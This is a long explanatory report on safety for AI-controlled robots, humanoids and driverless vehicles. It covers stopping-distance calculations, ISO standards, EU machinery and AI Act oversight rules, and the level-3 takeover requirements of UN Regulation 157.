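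Separation distances also do not protect a person who is already inside. Where someone can get completely into the protected space, ISO 13855 requires measures against an unexpected restart. If no sensor detects people inside, the reset and start controls must be out of reach from within the space, so that nobody can restart the machine while standing there. This rule would not have saved the worker in The Machine Record's account, who asked a colleague outside the robot cell to restart the robots while he watched from inside.

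### Slow robots and enabling switches

Technicians sometimes have to stand next to a moving robot, usually to teach it positions or find a fault. The main standard for this work is ISO 10218, whose first part appeared in a new edition as ISO's *Robotics* (2025). In its manual reduced-speed mode, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, the same limit as in the 1980s. At that speed, an arm half a metre from the technician takes two seconds to arrive:

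0.5 m ÷ 0.25 m/s = 2 s

That is just enough for the slow reaction in Sugimoto's experiment if the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to halt. From 20 centimetres away, even the average reaction would be too slow. Low speed helps least close to the arm, where technicians often have to work.

Slowing a robot arm makes a collision less violent. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm has one sixty-fourth of the kinetic energy it has at 2 metres per second. It can still crush someone against a wall or a fixture, because the motors keep pushing after contact.

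An enabling switch shortens the technician's response time. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, since a startled person may do either. The technician's fingers are already on the switch, so they don't have to reach for a stop button. The switch also works if the technician faints or the robot arm knocks the pendant away. Otherwise, the technician still has to perceive the movement and decide that it is wrong.

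Hold-to-run controls work similarly, because the robot moves only while someone presses the button. ISO 13855 describes single-hand and foot controls of this kind as protecting only the person who operates them. A colleague on the far side of the robot arm depends on the operator to notice the danger and let go.

### Keeping a moving robot away from a moving person

Fences are impractical where people and robots work on the same parts. In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated most of its requirements. The specification describes three methods, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. A worker can guide the robot by hand, the robot can keep its distance from people, or the robot can limit the force with which it touches them.

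Force limiting needs no reaction time because it allows contact only when the force is too weak to injure. The safe level of force depends on what the robot is holding, since a force that is harmless with a rounded gripper may be dangerous with a blade.

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person, and the robot slows down or stops before the gap between them becomes too small. Under ISO/TS 15066, the smallest permissible gap is the sum of six distances. In the example below, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to begin braking and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

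| Part of the separation distance | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| How far the robot moves before it begins to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| How far the robot moves while braking | measured for the robot | 0.15 m |
| **Subtotal** | | **0.89 m** |
| How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor | extra |
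| Error in the measured position of the person | depends on the sensor | extra |
| Error in the measured position of the robot | depends on the robot | extra |

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 contains a similar formula for moving machinery. According to Pilz, it adds the change in the hazard's position to the static formula. In this example, the robot would travel 0.40 metres in 0.4 seconds at full speed. Steady braking shortens that by 0.15 metres, so the added distance is 0.25 metres and the total is again 0.89 metres. The formula also has a term for a robot that is speeding up when the sensor triggers.

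When someone comes within 0.89 metres, a robot can slow down and keep working, then stop only if they come closer still. Slowing to 0.25 metres per second, with equally hard braking, reduces the subtotal to 0.31 metres, mainly because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to walk.

The subtotal depends heavily on the person's speed. If somebody runs at 5 metres per second, it rises to 2.25 metres. A system set up for people walking may still be moving when the runner reaches it.

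### What changes when AI controls the robot

The calculation works for any controller, including an AI system, as long as its inputs are right. The designer has to know how long the robot takes to stop, and the sensors have to detect people reliably. The robot must also stay within known limits of speed and space, and stopping it must be safe.

A robot that repeats a fixed program makes the same movements each time, so an engineer can measure which one takes longest to stop. An AI system may choose combinations of speed, load and reach that nobody has measured. The designer can still base calculations on the worst combination the robot is physically capable of, or have a separate function enforce a limit. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 includes functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance. It requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition, according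 to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

Unpredictable speed makes the necessary gap larger. Suppose the controller in the example can accelerate the robot from 1 to 1.5 metres per second in the 0.1 seconds before braking begins. The robot then needs 0.45 seconds to stop instead of 0.3, and the subtotal rises from 0.89 to about 1.34 metres. A gap based on the planned speed will therefore be too small, so the designer needs to use the highest speed the robot can reach in that time.

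Unpredictable movement also enlarges the area that people have to stay out of. ISO 10218-1 allows designers to restrict a robot's movement with mechanical stops or software limits, which can work whatever path the AI system chooses. The limits must allow for what the robot picks up, because a robot holding a metre-long bar can hit someone well outside the zone that its maker calculated for the bare arm.

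Detecting people is harder to guarantee. A light curtain triggers when anything interrupts its beams, so it doesn't have to recognise a person, and manufacturers can test it with an object of specified size. Many AI systems have to recognise people and can get it wrong, as Uber's self-driving system did in Tempe. In factories, reflections and dust can also disrupt a robot's perception, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

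The time a camera system takes to recognise a person also adds to the required gap. In the example, the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so each extra tenth of a second before braking adds 26 centimetres. If recognition takes half a second instead of a tenth, the subtotal grows from 0.89 to 1.93 metres.

Vecellio Segate and Daly (2023), in *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots*, list badly calibrated detection and slow response among the risks of AI-driven collaborative robots. They still propose a new EU regulation under which these robots would enforce safety rules on both their own movements and the people they work with. They argue that this may be safer and cheaper than human enforcement. Speed and separation monitoring already enforces one such rule automatically, but it uses a fixed calculation. If the learning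 system that chooses the movements also enforced the rules, a single error could both cause a dangerous movement and prevent the stop, a weakness that an independent runtime monitor avoids.

### Functional safety and AI

Functional safety is engineers' term for the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. ISO 13849, the usual standard for machinery, grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. A function at level d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit, a humanoid robot made by the US company Agility Robotics, has a safety controller whose functions meet level d.

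A grade such as level d does not measure how often a working detector overlooks someone. Suppose a robot meets ten people an hour and fails to recognise one in 10,000. Even if no component ever breaks, it will overlook someone every 1,000 hours on average, a thousand times as often as level d would allow. Better electronics would not help, so the developer would have to show that the detector recognises people in almost every posture, kind of clothing and lighting it will encounter.

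Standards for AI in functional safety are at an early stage. In 2024, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published a technical report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing functional-safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional measures, and technology for which no known measures are sufficient. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The two organisations then began work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements. EU law has separate rules for safety components that use machine learning.

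Companies are moving ahead before the standards are ready. NVIDIA sells a computing platform for AI-based robot safety, which Agility is building into the system that detects people around its Digit robot. Agility is also joining an inspection lab that NVIDIA runs for such systems. Because NVIDIA also supplies the technology, its lab's approval would be weaker evidence of safety than approval by an independent tester.

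### Robots that fall when they stop

All the calculations so far assume that a stopped machine is safe. This is reasonable for a press, and the US regulation reinforces it by requiring brakes that need power to release, so they engage if the power fails. Many robot arms have brakes that work the same way.

A two-legged humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* gives the example of a 150-pound (68-kilogram) robot, which falls if someone cuts the power to its motors. The fall may be more dangerous than whatever made them stop it, so an emergency stop that simply disconnects the motors could injure the person it was supposed to protect.

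In a simple model, a falling robot is a rigid rod 1.75 metres tall that starts at a lean of five degrees. It takes about 1.25 seconds to fall, and its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A person walking towards it covers 2.2 metres in the 1.35 seconds from detection to impact. The falling robot can also reach 1.75 metres from its feet, so the separation distance comes to about 3.9 metres, even though the robot was standing still before it fell. A real robot bends at the joints and may collapse into a smaller area, but 0.89 metres would clearly not be enough.

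Designers can instead let the robot reach a stable posture before it loses power. By the third generation of Agility Robotics' Digit robot, a remote emergency stop was the robot's only functional-safety feature, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company later added a category 1 stop, which Automation World describes as keeping the motors powered while the robot slows down and then cutting the power.

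The newest model, Digit 5, uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if it needs to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This robot is in a safe state when it kneels or sits, but not when it stands without power.

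A humanoid robot needs time to sit down safely, and its motors, battery and balance software must all keep working until it is down. The brake on a press works even when the rest of the press has failed, but a humanoid may have to use the faulty system to sit down. If a motor in one leg fails, the robot may have no safe way to stop, and the only protection left is to keep people out of the area where it could fall.

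The right way to stop can also depend on the task. A robot carrying a heavy part may have to put it down first, and a robot on a staircase cannot kneel where it is. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, says that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's permission to act triggers the correct response.

### Standards for balancing robots

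Existing robot standards were not much help to Agility. Most are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay stable without power, as a study group of the engineers' association IEEE (2025) pointed out. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels.

Work on the standard began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. The draft still has to go through further rounds of comment and voting, and its requirements can change. The German standards body DIN says a project to adopt it as a European standard has been under way since January 2026.

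Even a finished ISO 25785-1 would cover only the robot itself, not how companies install and use it, which ISO plans to address in a separate second part. It also applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. ISO (2025) describes a similar limit for the second part of ISO 10218. The humanoid that broke dishes among restaurant guests in March 2026 would fall outside both standards. For places open to the public, ISO points to other standards, including ISO 13482, which covers service robots.

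In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft guideline proposing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including standards for testing and safety governance. Xinhua reports that China already had more than 400 humanoid models by July, and that a government programme aims for the capacity to deploy 10,000 units by the end of 2026. Many robots could therefore be at work before the standards exist.

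Researchers have not filled the gap either. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with standards, and researchers were slow to adopt the most important ones. A method for falling safely may therefore work in a laboratory before anyone has agreed how to test it for approval.

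### Deaths and operating hours

An early robot death shows what can happen when a person enters a machine's space and nothing stops the machine. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a Ford factory in Michigan where robots made by Litton Industries fetched parts from shelves. On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system had a fault. A worker, Robert Williams, climbed into the storage racks to get parts by hand, and a robot struck and killed him. In 1983 a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million.

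Robot-related deaths at work have been rare. Larry Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, counted 41 in the US between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. Most involved stationary robots, and many happened during maintenance, when people have to go behind the fence. This suggests that fences and light curtains protect people well in normal operation, but proving it would require knowing how many hours people spent near robots during normal operation and during maintenance.

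Humanoid robots do not yet have a comparable record. Before Digit 5, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning none that could safely share a space with people. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. But the earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safe a humanoid is without barriers.

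The 65,000 hours would be too few even if the robots had spent them all among people. If nobody had been hurt in that time, we could rule out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above about one in 22,000 hours. To show a rate below one in a million hours, the robots would need about three million hours without an injury, 46 times as many.

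## What does EU law require of AI-enabled machinery?

In the European Union, a manufacturer may sell a factory robot or driverless warehouse truck only after a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the machine meets a list of safety requirements. The Machinery Directive sets those requirements until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Neither law covers cars, weapons or many household appliances. Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the Directive, so for years workplaces will contain machines built to either law.

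Many of the requirements in the Regulation's Annex III, including those on emergency stops, come from the Directive. The Directive has no specific rules for machines that drive themselves or learn, but the Regulation does. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) points out that these rules avoid the term "AI" and refer to autonomy and self-learning.

### The emergency stop

Annex III requires manufacturers to fit machines with at least one emergency stop. The stop must work in every operating mode and be easy to see and quick to reach. It must end the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks and, where necessary, trigger a protective movement. For a humanoid robot, that movement could be sitting down before the motors lose power.

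The Regulation lets a manufacturer leave out the emergency stop only on hand-held and hand-guided machines, or where the device would not lessen the risk. The second exemption applies if the device would not shorten the machine's stopping time or would not allow the special measures the danger requires. Neither condition depends on how fast people react. A robot arm that can reach a worker in a quarter of a second still needs an emergency stop if pressing it halts the arm sooner. Nobody could press it in time to prevent the first blow, but a colleague could use it to free a trapped worker, as one did at Tesla's factory in Austin. The manufacturer must prevent the first blow in some other way, because an emergency stop may only back up other safeguards.

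The Regulation's section on stopping, which includes the emergency stop, does not apply to a machine's travelling function. Under that section, a driverless truck therefore needs an emergency stop for its forks but not for its driving. Separate rules require the truck to slow down, stop and stay put safely under every load, speed and gradient its maker allows for. The maker may still fit an emergency stop that halts the whole truck, for instance if the risk assessment shows a need for one.

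### Machines that keep learning

Annex III has three extra requirements for the control systems of machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must be able to record data on how the safety software reaches its decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. It must also allow the machine to be corrected at all times so that it stays safe.

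A warehouse truck's movement space could be the aisles between the shelves. This limit keeps the truck out of the canteen, but the truck can still hit someone in an aisle. The limit also fails if the truck can learn to bypass it. The Regulation therefore forbids the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

The more plausible reading of the duty to keep the machine correctable "at all times" is that it must remain correctable throughout its working life. If a truck learns to take corners too tightly, for example, a technician must be able to restore an earlier version of its software or tighten its limits. The duty could also mean that a person must be able to override any movement before it does harm, but no manufacturer could achieve that for an arm that reaches a worker in a quarter of a second. The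 clause mentions neither a person nor a deadline, so its wording does not settle which reading is correct.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a truck whose software keeps learning in use, but perhaps not one whose maker froze its software after training. The difference matters because safety functions that evolve through machine learning need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by national authorities. If frozen software falls outside the term, the maker of an AI camera system that detects people could in some cases do the assessment itself, provided it followed harmonised standards.

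### Which decisions can a learning system make?

Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues note in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (2021) that freezing the software does not necessarily make it easy to assess. They worked at KAN, a German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, and at Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. While the EU was still drafting the Machinery Regulation, they proposed a test for whether a machine's automated decisions are compatible with the Directive.

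| What the machine decides | Compatible with the Directive? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its decisions cannot affect safety | Yes | A robot learns how to load a pallet, within fixed limits on size and weight |
| Its decisions affect safety, and proven methods can assess them | Yes | A simple decision-tree program shuts down a die-casting plant when it detects a faulty sensor |
| Proven methods cannot assess its decisions, but the machine's design keeps the risk acceptable | Yes, under conditions | A truck learns its routes, while conventional software adjusts its speed to avoid collisions |
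| Proven methods cannot assess its decisions, and the design cannot keep the risk acceptable | No | A truck also learns how to adjust its speed |

The two trucks in the table are otherwise much alike. Both work in a marked area that people can enter freely, and both have sensors to prevent collisions. One is incompatible because its learning method is impossible to interpret and keeps changing during operation, so its maker cannot show that the risk stays acceptable. That truck is not necessarily more dangerous than the other.

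Mattiuzzo and colleagues give conditions for accepting the second truck. Its developers would need a recognised method for building the software, such as one in a harmonised standard, and a way to check how reliable the algorithm is. The speed function would have to be as reliable as any other safety function of the same importance. After each round of learning, a check would have to confirm that the truck still stayed within the limits in the risk assessment.

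Even a harmless-looking decision can affect safety if it triggers a safeguard more often. The pallet robot has safety functions that enforce its limits on size and weight, and the risk assessment assumes a limit on how often they will be triggered. If such a function fails once in 10,000 uses and the robot triggers it once a day, the function will fail about once in 27 years. If the robot learns a faster way of loading that triggers it ten times a day, the function will fail about once in 2.7 years, even though the function itself hasn't changed. The manufacturer therefore has to cap how often the learned strategy can trigger it.

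None of the compatible machines in the test depends on a person stepping in at the last moment, so the test is useful for fast machines. The practical advice for these is to let AI choose the route but keep it out of the function that slows or stops the truck. The Regulation is more permissive, as it expressly provides for self-evolving safety functions but requires a notified body to assess them. The notified body then needs an accepted method of judging whether the function is reliable enough, which is the difficulty Mattiuzzo and colleagues described.

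### The supervisor of a driverless truck

The Regulation has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless trucks. In autonomous mode, the machine ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function, which lets a person check on it remotely from time to time and give it limited orders. The supervisor can start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but cannot steer it around someone. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

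Mahler argues that writers who found little guidance on smart robots in the Regulation should look again, although he considers the Regulation a limited and conservative answer to the European Parliament's 2017 call for a law on robotics. He concludes that it treats supervision as crucial for autonomous robots, and he is right that a truck may not run without supervision where the supervisory function is required. But the supervisor does not provide the basic protection against collisions. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. Depending on the risk assessment, the truck must also work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both.

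The supervisor's remote commands, including the stop, are supposed to work only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen, and while the protective devices are operational. This condition would make no sense if people were the main safeguard. Read literally, it means a broken sensor would disable the remote stop just when the supervisor most needed it. It is tolerable only because another clause requires protective devices either to stay fully effective or to trigger a stop, so the machine should already be stopping when the supervisor finds out about the fault.

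Annex III also requires designers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress, and lists avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" as one principle. The Uber operator in Tempe had to do this kind of monitoring, though the Regulation does not cover cars. The maker of a warehouse truck should therefore not rely on a supervisor watching a screen for a whole shift. But a supervisor who is doing something else when an alert arrives will take longer to respond.

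### An alert one second before impact

The supervisory function must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention, including those that are only impending. The Regulation does not specify how early the alert must come. Suppose a driverless truck is moving at 2 metres per second when a worker steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres ahead, and the truck immediately alerts its supervisor:

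available time = 2 m ÷ 2 m/s = 1 s

If the truck brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.33 metres to stop. A supervisor as quick as the average subject in Sugimoto's robot experiment would press stop after 0.53 seconds, when the truck has covered 1.06 metres. The total stopping distance of 2.39 metres is too long, so the truck hits the worker at about 1.1 metres per second. A supervisor who needed 2.72 seconds, the average in the driving experiments, would press stop 1.72 seconds after the impact.

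The truck can prevent the collision on its own. If its sensor takes a tenth of a second to detect the worker, the truck travels 20 centimetres before braking and stops 47 centimetres short of the worker.

The two duties are compatible if the truck handles the last second before a collision and the supervisor handles slower problems. A supervisor can usefully respond to a load that is gradually slipping, smoke in an aisle or a person lying beside a truck that has already stopped. If supervisors respond like the drivers in the takeover experiments, they would need an alert about six seconds before impact, with the truck still 12 metres away, for 19 in 20 of them to stop it in time. An alert one second before impact may satisfy the wording of the Regulation, but it does not count as protection against the collision. A truck that relies on the supervisor to avoid the worker is not performing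 its safety functions by itself, so its maker has broken the rule on control systems, however promptly the alert arrives.

The rules on human error support this reading. They require control systems to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not create hazardous situations, and it is foreseeable that a supervisor will miss an alert that leaves one second to act.

A truck that fails to recognise the worker is the harder case. It neither brakes nor alerts the supervisor, because both functions depend on the same detection. A second, independent sensor would help, as would an enclosed zone, which keeps workers away from the truck even when it fails to detect them. If the maker cannot show that an AI detector is reliable enough, the risk assessment should lead to a fence, another kind of detector or both, since more supervision would not make up for a missed detection.

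### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a separate rule on human oversight for high-risk AI systems, which include some AI used as a safety component in products. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

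Article 14 then lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or override its output. Under Article 14(4)(e), they must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

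Article 14 does not set a time within which the intervention must succeed. The best argument that it requires timely intervention rests on the word "effectively". If the person overseeing a truck can press the stop button only after a collision, the oversight is not effective and does not prevent or minimise the risk. However, the article requires only proportionate measures and treats oversight mainly as a protection against remaining risks. Clause (e) specifies the condition in which the system must come to rest, but not how soon.

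The more convincing reading of Article 14 is that human oversight must work against the risks for which the supplier relies on it. On this reading, a supplier could not rely on a stop button to address a danger that lasts one second, but it would not have to slow the machine down until a person could intervene. It could use automatic protection against fast dangers and human oversight for the rest. The Machinery Regulation divides protection in the same way, but it expressly makes the emergency stop a backup, whereas under Article 14 that conclusion depends on interpretation.

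### How machinery moved out of the AI Act

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, alongside the product law. For products covered by Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the EU writes the AI requirements into the product law instead. Machinery was in Section A until 27 July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to Section B.

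The move means that Article 14 will not apply directly to AI that counts as high-risk because of its role in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws it makes under powers given by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the period. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

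The delegated acts must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act's requirements on:

- risk management, training data, technical documentation and automatic logging
- instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- quality management and the keeping of logs
- monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents

The Commission has some freedom in wording these acts, which must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act but need not copy it. If it copied Article 14's stop-button clause into Annex III, a driverless truck might need a stop control for its driving, which the Regulation's section on stopping does not require. Copying Article 14's duty to enable monitoring could also encourage the long spells of concentration that designers are meant to avoid under Annex III. The Commission could prevent both problems by stating that human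 oversight supplements automatic protection and that suppliers may rely on oversight only where people have enough time to intervene.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that the Commission has launched the process for the delegated acts. No draft text appears to have been public by early December 2026. Until the acts apply, the binding rules are as follows.

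| Period | Binding requirements for AI in new machinery |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving and autonomous machines |
| By 2 August 2028 | The Machinery Regulation with the AI requirements added by the delegated acts |

In the meantime, manufacturers may also use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that follows them is presumed to meet Annex III's requirements for such systems. But Annex III does not yet contain the requirements that the delegated acts are supposed to add, so the presumption currently covers little beyond the clauses on self-evolving machines.

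The move did not take away any protection workers already had, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements did not yet apply to AI in products. They were due to apply from August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them by a year for all such products, including those that stayed in Section A. If the Commission adopts complete rules on time, machinery will be subject to them no later than if it had stayed in Section A. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements will not cover machinery in the meantime.

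Some duties may disappear even if the Commission acts on time. The list for the delegated acts omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. These organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and employers must inform workers before using such a system at the workplace. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers the design and construction of machines, so these duties fit poorly there. Employers still have obligations under general workplace safety law, and the Machinery Regulation allows member states to set their own rules for protecting people who use machines. But a supervisor's ability to intervene in time depends partly on training and workload, which the manufacturer does not control.

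The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. According to its preamble, an AI system has a safety function only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation, convenience or better performance do not qualify. Software that brakes a truck when it detects workers would qualify, but software that only plans the truck's route might not, even though a bad route could send the truck into a crowded aisle. High-risk status also depends on whether the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, so the unclear meaning of "self-evolving" could affect which machines the delegated acts cover.

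### The forklift and the dispute over the move

Ståhl and Romani, who represent the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), object to the move. They describe a scenario in which a forklift has an AI system that is supposed to detect an imminent collision and brake. When a colleague suddenly walks out from behind some boxes, the system does not detect the danger, and the driver has to brake hard to prevent a collision. Nobody can later establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because there is no record.

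The driver in this story had enough time, but if the colleague had been slightly closer, the outcome would have depended entirely on the AI system. At 3 metres per second, a driver who reacts after one second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 4.5 metres to stop. An automatic brake that reacts after 0.2 seconds needs 2.1 metres. If the colleague appears 3 metres ahead, even an alert driver cannot stop in time, so only the automatic brake can prevent the collision.

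Ståhl and Romani argue that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's rules on matters such as data governance, bias and quality management. They fear that the Commission will produce a weaker version of those rules, and they point out that standards cannot create protections missing from the law. They are right about standards, and the Regulation has no comparable rules on training data. But it does have some rules aimed at AI, including the logging requirement for self-evolving machines. If that requirement covers the forklift's braking system, a record of its decisions should exist for a year. The record would not directly help the driver or a safety representative, because the Regulation provides for it only so that manufacturers can prove compliance when a national authority asks.

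industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, wrote during the negotiations that the move rested on a mistaken assumption that product safety law alone could deal with the risks of AI. The federation also asked for evidence that keeping machinery in Section A placed a disproportionate burden on manufacturers. An ETUC statement from May 2026, republished in EAKL's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), called the change unnecessary because the AI Act already had mechanisms to prevent duplicate paperwork.

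The case for the move is that machinery makers would otherwise have to follow two overlapping laws. Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machinery industry association, warned of "burdensome double regulation" and said the AI Act was delaying industry's use of AI, according to PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. Ten governments, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. The EU's legislators gave similar reasons in the preamble to the Omnibus, which also refers to the special nature of machinery and the need to keep protection consistent with the AI Act.

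The practical benefit is that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component under the AI Act and for the complete machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. EUROGIP thinks the purpose is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but adds that the actual effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

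The legislators' reasoning partly supports the unions. One passage in the preamble describes the AI Act's requirements as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, while another justifies the move by possible overlaps with the Machinery Regulation. Both can be true, because two laws may have different requirements but still involve similar files and procedures. However, the AI Act allowed manufacturers to combine much of that work, and its high-risk duties had not begun to apply to machinery, so any claim about their cost was a forecast.

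Industry did not support every version of the move either. VDMA wrote in a position paper that moving machinery to Section B could reduce bureaucracy, but that the negotiators had added complicated new provisions. It recommended keeping the original arrangement if they could not agree on a substantial simplification. Unions and manufacturers therefore both worried about replacing known requirements with ones not yet written, although the unions feared weaker protection and the manufacturers feared more confusion.

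Industry groups and the ETUC disagreed more sharply about notified bodies. In *Joint industry position*, industry groups complained that a Commission consultation on high-risk AI was creating further uncertainty about the machinery that notified bodies must assess. Industry also asked the EU to postpone these assessments for machinery that uses AI. The ETUC strongly opposed this because it considered independent assessment crucial for the people who work with these machines. The Omnibus did not postpone the assessments. From 20 January 2027, the maker of a forklift with a self-evolving emergency brake will need a notified body to assess the brake, although as of August 2026 the Machinery Regulation had no harmonised standards on AI to guide the assessment.

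## What happens to traffic law when the driver is only a fallback?

Machinery law allows a factory machine to run with nobody at the controls, but road traffic law originally required every vehicle to have a driver who could control it at every moment. Many countries have relaxed this requirement for automated cars. In some of these cars, the person in the driving seat may look away and has to drive only when the car issues a takeover request, while others need no driver.

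### From a driver in control to Article 34bis

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common rules so that people can drive across borders. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Article 13 requires the driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. The 1949 Geneva convention has similar rules and binds some countries that never joined the Vienna one, including the United States.

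A 2016 amendment to the Vienna Convention kept the requirement that a car have a driver, but accepted systems that steer or brake for the driver if they met UN vehicle regulations or if the driver could override them or switch them off.

Article 34bis removed the requirement to have a driver for some cars. It has been in force since 14 July 2022, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*. A vehicle counts as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules and domestic law on operating such vehicles. The UK government (2021) described this as "deeming" the old requirement to be satisfied.

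The amendment, published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), also defines an automated driving system as one that does all the driving on a sustained basis, including steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to other traffic. An emergency brake that acts for a second does not qualify, and neither does a system that steers but leaves the driver to watch the road.

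Article 34bis applies only in countries whose rules the system meets. A car that is allowed to drive itself in Germany could therefore need a driver when it crosses the border. Vehicle regulations and national laws also have to settle who must take over, how quickly, and who is responsible for a mistake, because the article does not.

These laws often refer to the levels of automation in SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and react at once. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request. At level 4, the car drives itself within its operating limits and can reach a safe state without human help.

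### A takeover under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed international rules for a takeover at level 3. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval under the regulation in December 2021.

The original version allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The 01 series of amendments, in force since 4 January 2023, raised the limit to 130 kilometres per hour. Above 60, the car must be able to change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can try to move out of traffic before it stops.

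The driver can switch the system on only while sitting in the driving seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over. The car then keeps checking for at least two separate signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, each from the last 30 seconds. If it finds fewer than two, it must immediately warn the driver, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

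Once the car has issued a takeover request, the following times apply.

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
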